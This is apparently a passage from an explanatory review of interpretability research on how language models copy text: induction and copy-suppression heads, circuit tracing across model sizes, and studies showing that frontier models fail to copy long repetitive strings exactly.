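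The kinds of head were also nearly the same at each size. Name movers, inhibition heads and heads that suppress copying appear in all the circuits, but the one in Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads. The criteria were fairly loose, since a head that fed the inhibition heads only needed an above-average score on the relevant test to count as an induction or duplicate token head. The three stages seem to recur, but at some of them up to half of the effect may come from heads that don't fit the description.

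In most models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name movers appear between 2 and 8 billion. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it more slowly, at about the pace of Pythia-160M.

The heads in the circuit change during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. Xu found similar turnover among the heads that copy random tokens. Circuits in larger models generally kept more of their components from one training snapshot to the next.

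Larger models also had more components in their circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on the name task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models give the same role to more heads instead of making each head more specialised. The evidence for this is weaker than for the shared algorithm, because the average for each model includes snapshots from before it had learned the task, and the smallest model never learned it. Circuit size also differs from the number of heads that are essential to the task, since Venkatesh ruined performance on it in Pythia and Qwen2.5 by removing one to five heads.

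The growth may also depend on how researchers search for circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for the name task one prompt at a time, using both an older method and an improved version. The improved version keeps only the components whose contributions a head needs to attend where it does. The table gives the average number of components per circuit, counting a component once for each position where it acts.

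| Model | Older method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 |

The older method makes the circuit in the largest model look more than five times the size of the one in Pythia-160M, but most of this difference disappears with the improved method. This doesn't refute the result from Tigges and colleagues, because the three models come from different families and Tigges and colleagues used a third method. But it shows that the number of components found can depend on noise in the search as well as on the model.

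Franco and colleagues also found that one model can use different circuits for different versions of the sentence. GPT-2's circuit depends strongly on the order of the two names, while Pythia-160M's depends more on small changes in wording. A circuit averaged over many templates, like the original 26-head circuit, can hide these differences.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the score the model gives to the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it mainly keeps the model from copying too readily.

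Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word is already in the context. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head's query represents the token the model is about to predict, rather than the token just read, as in an induction head.

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a query that represents the token as a prediction matches the key of that same token better than any other key. The team then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved:

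share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left / change with the head's whole effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, which is unusually high for behaviour on ordinary text rather than on a single task. The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Copy suppression explains why the same kind of head can hurt performance on the name task in one model and help in another. In GPT-2 small, the name movers strongly predict "Mary", so the head suppresses that name. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that earlier components already predict both names, and the suppression heads lower the prediction for the one that occurs more often, "John".

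Copy suppression also explains part of why the model recovers when researchers remove copying heads. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppression heads have less to suppress. The two suppression heads account for 39% of the recovery in this case. Backup name movers account for some of the rest by attending more to "Mary" once the name movers are gone. Because of both effects, the damage from removing a head can understate how much copying it normally does.

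In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found heads that score high on prefix matching but lower the probability of the token they attend to. Copy suppression probably explains these heads too, and McDougall and colleagues treat them as copy suppression heads. On repeated random tokens, a copy suppression head in a later layer would attend to whatever token the induction heads predict, so it would get a high prefix matching score without comparing prefixes itself.

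Nobody seems to have checked this directly in Olsson and colleagues' models. But copy suppression doesn't require more than 16 layers, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both show it with 12. The apparent threshold may be specific to one series of models or to the random-token test.

### Answer letters in a 70-billion-parameter model

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, is the largest model in which researchers have traced this kind of choice. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. Each question lists four answers, labelled (A) to (D), and the prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the model has to produce the right letter next. All four letters follow an opening bracket, so the simple copying rule can't choose between them.

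Smaller models of the same design can't do this. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when the team scored the models on the answer's letter or its text. Guessing would give 25%.

| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has learned some of the answers but can't match them to their letters. It also failed a version of the task that required no knowledge, only finding the letter next to a given random token. The team suspects this is because such questions are rare in the training data, not because they are inherently hard for a small network to learn.

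The methods from GPT-2 worked in Chinchilla with little change. The logits are the sum of all the components' outputs, apart from a common scaling, so the team could calculate each component's direct contribution. A group of 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, made up 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter. Inserting only these components' outputs from one question into a run on another made the model give the first question's letter most of the time.

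The most interesting of the 32 are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. They rely on "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the term "content gatherer" from this study for the heads in their colour task. In both models, one group of heads determines which candidate is right and a later group copies it. The two circuits perform different tasks, however, so they are similar but not the same circuit at two sizes.

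### Three dimensions for four letters

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to find out what the correct letter heads look for. They split each query and key into its average and a remainder that varies between prompts and letters:

q·k = (q̄ + δq)·(k̄ + δk) = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

The terms with k̄ are the same for all four letters, so they can't affect which letter the head picks. In practice, nearly all the useful information was in the last term, δq·δk. The team could reduce the remainders δq and δk from 128 dimensions to three without making the heads any worse at picking the letter.

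In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the correct letter's cluster. We would expect three dimensions if the heads only distinguish four options, because four points vary around their average in at most three dimensions. The compression therefore shows that the heads make a simple distinction, but not what it is based on.

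The team guessed that the heads encode something like "second item in a list", in which case they should still work when the prompt looks different. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introduction made no significant difference. But when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task, and the correct letter heads barely attended to the numbers. The heads seem to combine general information about order with something specific to the letters A to D.

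Lieberum and colleagues call their results mixed. Existing methods can find the heads that matter in a model as large as Chinchilla, but even a very simple description of those heads failed once the labels changed. They also traced mainly the end of the circuit and used six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well. Because the smaller models can't do the task, the study can't show whether a circuit persists in larger models.

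### Differences between model families

Most of the replications so far compare models from the same family. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the ACL conference on computational linguistics, compares models from different families. Its task, comparing two numbers ("Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:"), does not involve copying, but it is a useful test of how far circuits generalise.

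In four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, one or two heads in a middle or late layer appeared to write the answer. The model's internal state clearly separated "yes" from "no" questions only after this layer. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the separation was already present before the layer with the strongest head. All six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even though their circuits differed.

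Bhardia and colleagues also conclude that the work is spread over many heads in the Llama and Gemma models. Their figures support this for Gemma but not clearly for Llama. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The separation described earlier is better evidence of a difference. No equally broad comparison seems to exist for the name task, so its consistency within Pythia may be weak evidence of how Llama or Qwen models choose a name.

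### Graphs that take attention as given

More recent methods trace features instead of whole heads. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as the word "Sally". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The Anthropic team used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size the company has not published.

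A graph assigns each connection a fixed strength, so the effects of features have to add linearly. Attention isn't linear, because its weights come from multiplying queries by keys and applying a softmax. The team therefore recorded the attention weights A(i, j) on the prompt and treated them as constants. The graph can then show what information moved between two positions, but not why the heads attended there.

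This leaves out the most important step in copying. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on two-layer models explained this better. They found the same gap in a multiple-choice question, where the graph led back to the right option without showing how the model chose it.

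### Explaining where the heads attend

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the query side and the key side. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum over all pairs of (query feature)ᵀ W (key feature)

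This has the same form as the score in the two-layer models, but with features instead of tokens. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to a position.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the team found two steps that resemble the original circuit. One set of heads attends from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt" and records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Another set attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". But these later heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they match on meaning as well as on the token. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model used both kinds of match, attending to a token both because it followed "Mary" and because it was an aunt's name.

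To test this, the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. When the team also kept the remaining heads' attention fixed, removing the feature from fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. Other heads evidently compensate in this model, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

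In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the tokens of an option that carry a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to a wrong option made the model choose that option. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model computes the feature. Their method also explains a head's score for one position at a time, but how much the head attends to a position depends on how that position's score compares with all the others. They did not examine the role of word order.

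Others have developed similar methods for open models. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of interpretable directions in which queries and keys line up, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals that direct attention in the name task, then tested each description on new text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model's signals were the hardest to describe, but with only one model from each family, these results don't establish a trend with size.

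In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at what individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across a wide range of text. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One of the middle-layer heads matches rhyming words. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. Its matching is loose, but it copies the token it finds just as a literal induction head would.

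Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the passages that activated it most contained such a question. The head attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, such as the next speaker in a dialogue, and copies information from there. They think this is probably one general behaviour rather than several unrelated ones, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

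## Exact copying by the strongest models

The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] gives a single answer only if the same token has followed A every time. If different tokens have followed it, a model needs more information to choose between them. The few words before A usually provide that information in ordinary prose, but often don't in very repetitive text. Two studies from 2026 found that some of the strongest models of the time could not copy such repetitive text reliably.

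### One prefix, several suffixes

Suppose a model has to copy the string 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 and has written 0 1 0 0 1 so far. It should next write the sixth symbol, which is 1. The table shows what the model finds if it searches the original for the last few symbols it has written.

| Symbols to match | Places in the original | Symbols that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 |
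| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matching one or two symbols mostly points to the wrong answer, and only a three-symbol match finds the right place. Longer strings need longer matches. In a random string of 1,000 symbols, the last 20 almost always occur only once, since there are about a million possible sequences of that length. But if a string repeats a block of four symbols, with a change only about once every 50 symbols, long stretches are identical, and the model has to match at least as far back as the last change to tell them apart.

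A model that counts would avoid the problem, because after writing five symbols, whatever those five were, it would write the sixth symbol of the original.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied which of several possible successors five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend to. When a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* occurred seven times in a row, one head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one attended most to the first, and one attended about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

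In a harder test, the prompt contained three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times in random order, so a token could have a different successor in each version. Most of the heads attended more to the successor from the matching version. One of them attended to all versions equally at first and favored the matching one only after the first three repetitions. These heads clearly use more context than the current token, but the study only recorded attention in one layer of one small model.

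Experiments that remove heads suggest that the choice affects what a model predicts. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models favoured the token that had come directly after the repeated one, and removing heads with high induction scores greatly weakened this preference. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that without the top induction heads, the probability was spread over tokens from several earlier passages instead of concentrated on the right one. Induction heads therefore help a model distinguish similar passages, at least when the surrounding text differs enough.

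### Two-symbol strings and lists of data

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. The models had to copy strings made from two different symbols. There were 50 strings in each of five length bands, from 128–255 symbols to 2,048–4,095, and all the strings fit easily into the models' context windows. The team chose symbols that each model reads as single tokens, so the tokenizer didn't make the task harder.

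Some strings were 95% a's and 5% b's in random order, which gives long runs of a's. The team built others by repeatedly writing the string so far, a random symbol and the string again. Starting from 0, this might give 0 1 0 and then 0 1 0 1 0 1 0.

A more practical task was to turn a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated signals, such as the motion of a pendulum, and repeated every 2 to 10 values. The scoring ignored formatting and compared only the numbers.

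Every model failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

The fall in accuracy with length does not necessarily mean that models copy worse toward the end of a long string, because one wrong symbol makes the whole copy count as a failure. A model that gets each symbol right 99.9% of the time would copy 82% of 200-symbol strings perfectly, but only 14% of 2,000-symbol strings.

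A test at a fixed length avoids this problem. The team repeated a short random block of a's and b's until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped each symbol with probability p. For a block of m symbols, the share of blocks that survive without a flip is

(1 − p)^m

With blocks of four symbols, 92% survive if p is 0.02, and 32% survive if p is 0.25. The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus with blocks of 4, 6, 8 and 10 symbols. At every block length, all three models copied less accurately when more blocks survived.

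This result is what we would expect from a model that finds its place in the string by matching, because random flips make each place easier to recognise. If the difficulty lay in how much the model has to remember, strings with many flips would have been harder to copy, since they contain more information.

At least three of the models used little or no extended reasoning in these tests. The team ran Gemini at its low thinking setting and switched thinking off in DeepSeek and Qwen.

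### Why models match instead of counting

Wen and colleagues blame the way that transformers represent position. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The attention score then depends on the distance between the two positions:

score = q(i)ᵀ R(i − j) k(j)

Here R is the rotation for that distance. This makes it easy for a head to look back a fixed number of tokens, such as one, but copying by position requires a distance that changes with the length of the string. In the format the team analysed, with three tokens between the original and the copy, a model copying n symbols has to look back n + 2 positions, which is 12 for a string of 10 symbols and 1,002 for a string of 1,000.

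The team proved that a one-layer transformer cannot copy every string of up to five symbols from a two-symbol alphabet if its position encoding depends only on distance. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every string up to a length that depends on how large its weights may be. Large models therefore have enough layers to copy by position, but the team conjectures that training instead leads them to a mixture of counting and matching.

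Some of the evidence comes from small models that the team trained only to copy. Models trained on evenly random strings of up to 100 symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on repetitive ones, so they had probably learned to match. Models trained on strings with unequal shares of the two symbols copied nearly all kinds of string within the training lengths but failed on longer ones.

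The team also examined the attention of a two-layer RoPE model with three heads. The first layer attended partly to the markers around the string, which could help the model count, and partly to tokens a fixed distance back. In the second layer, the head attended to the right symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the markers stopped.

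The paper describes the fixed-distance pattern as typical of induction heads. In the original two-head circuit, however, the previous-token head attends a fixed distance back, while the induction head's distance varies with the text. The pattern still fits a matching mechanism, but the evidence comes from a tiny model and selected failures. Nobody seems to have examined the internals of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro while they copy such strings, so the explanation for these models is based only on their errors.

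A lack of training on copying doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. Qwen3-8B still failed on the test after the team fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples of copying two-symbol strings.

### Treating text as a grid

Wen and colleagues propose a position encoding called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column. Every line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the copy is on the line after the original, each symbol's column is the same in both lines or shifted by a constant. An attention head can then find the right symbol by attending to the row above, however long the string is.

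The team trained language models of three sizes with each encoding, then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows what percentage of strings each model copied perfectly when the two symbols appeared in unequal numbers.

| Parameters | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
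| 730 million | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

A RoPE model four times as large still copies none of the strings at 4K, while changing the positional encoding helps at every size. More training text didn't help the RoPE models much. A 730-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion scored 29.2% at 2K and still zero at 4K.

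The new encoding, 2D-RoPE, does little harm to other abilities. At 1.4 billion parameters, the 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 45.9% for RoPE. At 350 million, it averaged 40.4%, compared with 41.4% for RoPE.

The paper's fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model also beat the commercial models, but that comparison is less informative because the commercial models had no special training for the task. The method also depends on line breaks. If a passage has several lines, the distance between the original and the copy still varies, because the number of rows between them depends on the number of lines. A version that learns its own rows and columns also copied strings longer than those in training when another character replaced the line break, but the largest models in these tests had well under a billion parameters.

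### Knowing when to stop

To copy a string of 300 b's, a model only has to stop at the right point, since the next symbol is always b. Guo, Yang and colleagues tested copying in *Copying Under Repetition*, published in October 2026, with strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. Some were random letters, some were runs averaging about 100 identical letters, and some were one letter repeated throughout.

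The four models tested copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repetitive ones, either stopping early or writing far too much. The models were Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking disabled, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low and medium thinking, and GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with medium reasoning.

When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. If each token held four b's, the answer used 19,996 of the 20,000 tokens allowed, so the model probably kept writing until it reached the limit. Given 300 copies of another letter, it stopped too early. It returned no text for 43 of the 250 strings with long runs and 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, but it always returned some text for the random strings.

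Guo and colleagues proved that certain transformers must fail in this way. In these models, once a run of identical tokens is long enough, adding one more doesn't change the next prediction. A model that correctly writes the last b therefore predicts another b, and it keeps writing them until it runs out of context.

The proof relies on rounding, which more heads or wider layers don't prevent. Attention adds up a contribution from each earlier token, and a computer stores the total with a limited number of digits. With eight significant binary digits, for instance, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so repeatedly adding 1 never raises the total above 256.

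The theorem covers models with no position encoding and models whose position encoding only adjusts attention by an amount that stops changing beyond some distance. It doesn't cover models that use RoPE. The run may also have to be very long before failure is guaranteed. For a 60-layer model with 16-bit numbers and no position encoding, the formula in the proof gives a threshold of about 3.9 million tokens. The theorem therefore describes a failure that looks like Qwen3.5's overrun, but it doesn't explain why the overrun occurred at 300 letters.

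The team's training experiments come closer to current models. The team trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, many of them repetitive. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted every letter and the stopping point for strings near the maximum length, averaged over three runs.

| Position method | Layers | Random letters | Long runs | One letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
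| None | 6 | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| RoPE | 6 | 97% | 81% | 26% |
| ALiBi (penalty for distance) | 6 | 99.7% | 93% | 12% |
| Rotated values | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last model, position changes what a head reads but has no direct effect on where it attends. Four heads in the first layer rotate the values they read, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens. Together they can record each letter's distance from the start of the string as four remainders. The 1,000th letter, for example, has remainders 0, 6, 10 and 12, and no other position below 5,005 has the same four. The second layer can then find the letter with the right remainders.

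The remainders start to repeat at 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. The model was right on 98% of random strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long, lengths it never saw in training. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy dropped to 0.35%, which is strong evidence that it copies by position. When the team applied the same four periods to queries and keys, the model correctly predicted every letter in strings of one letter repeated 2,000 times, but never predicted the end.

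A two-layer model trained for the task can therefore do what the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 could not, so adding parameters may be a poor way to fix the problem.

### Copying clauses, code and keys

Most text that people want copied is less repetitive, but models can still fail to copy it exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce clauses from contracts, passages from scientific papers, Python code and random access keys. The table gives the percentage of exact copies before and after fine-tuning on such tasks.

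| Source | Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 5.7 | 90.1 | 16.3 | 96.5 |
| Papers | 68.3 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 94.5 |
| Code | 54.2 | 97.4 | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| Random keys | 53.6 | 56.0 | 67.2 | 90.0 |

The contract scores are weak evidence of how well the models copy, because the models also had to find the right clauses and put them in a structured format. Fine-tuning fixed most of these failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 56.0% on contracts without fine-tuning is weak evidence for the same reason.

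The random keys are a cleaner test. In one error, a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in the middle of a key but copied the characters around it correctly. Such errors occurred where the correct token's logit was only slightly below the strongest alternative's. Ministral-8B's score on the keys rose from 42.8% to 100% with an add-on that proposes text from the source and makes small corrections to the logits.

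Repetition can't explain these errors, since a few characters are enough to identify a position in a random key. The larger Qwen model made fewer of them, and the much larger models in *Copying Under Repetition* copied random letters almost perfectly. The prompts and strings differ, but errors on random text seem to become rarer with size, while those on repetitive text persist.

### When the expected continuation is wrong

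In *Inverse Scaling*, which came before these studies, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake instead of copying it. In another, the model had to end a pattern in an unexpected way. After A B A B A, the right answer is A, but the copying rule predicts B because B followed every earlier A. Larger models of the time were more likely to follow the copying rule and answer B.

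Newer models still make a related error. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, simple questions most people can answer. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key detail. Such errors are rare in the best models, which answered correctly in 96–98% of all attempts. The study did not repeat the 2023 tasks.

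No one seems to have published tests of long exact copying on models released since July 2026. The closest evidence comes from a group of questions in the same exam on reversing and editing strings, arithmetic, sorting and formatting rules. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model without tools would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon fell to 55.1% with less reasoning, so copying tests that switch reasoning off may understate what these models can do.

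The models also made 132 slips in simple text procedures on the exam, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer.
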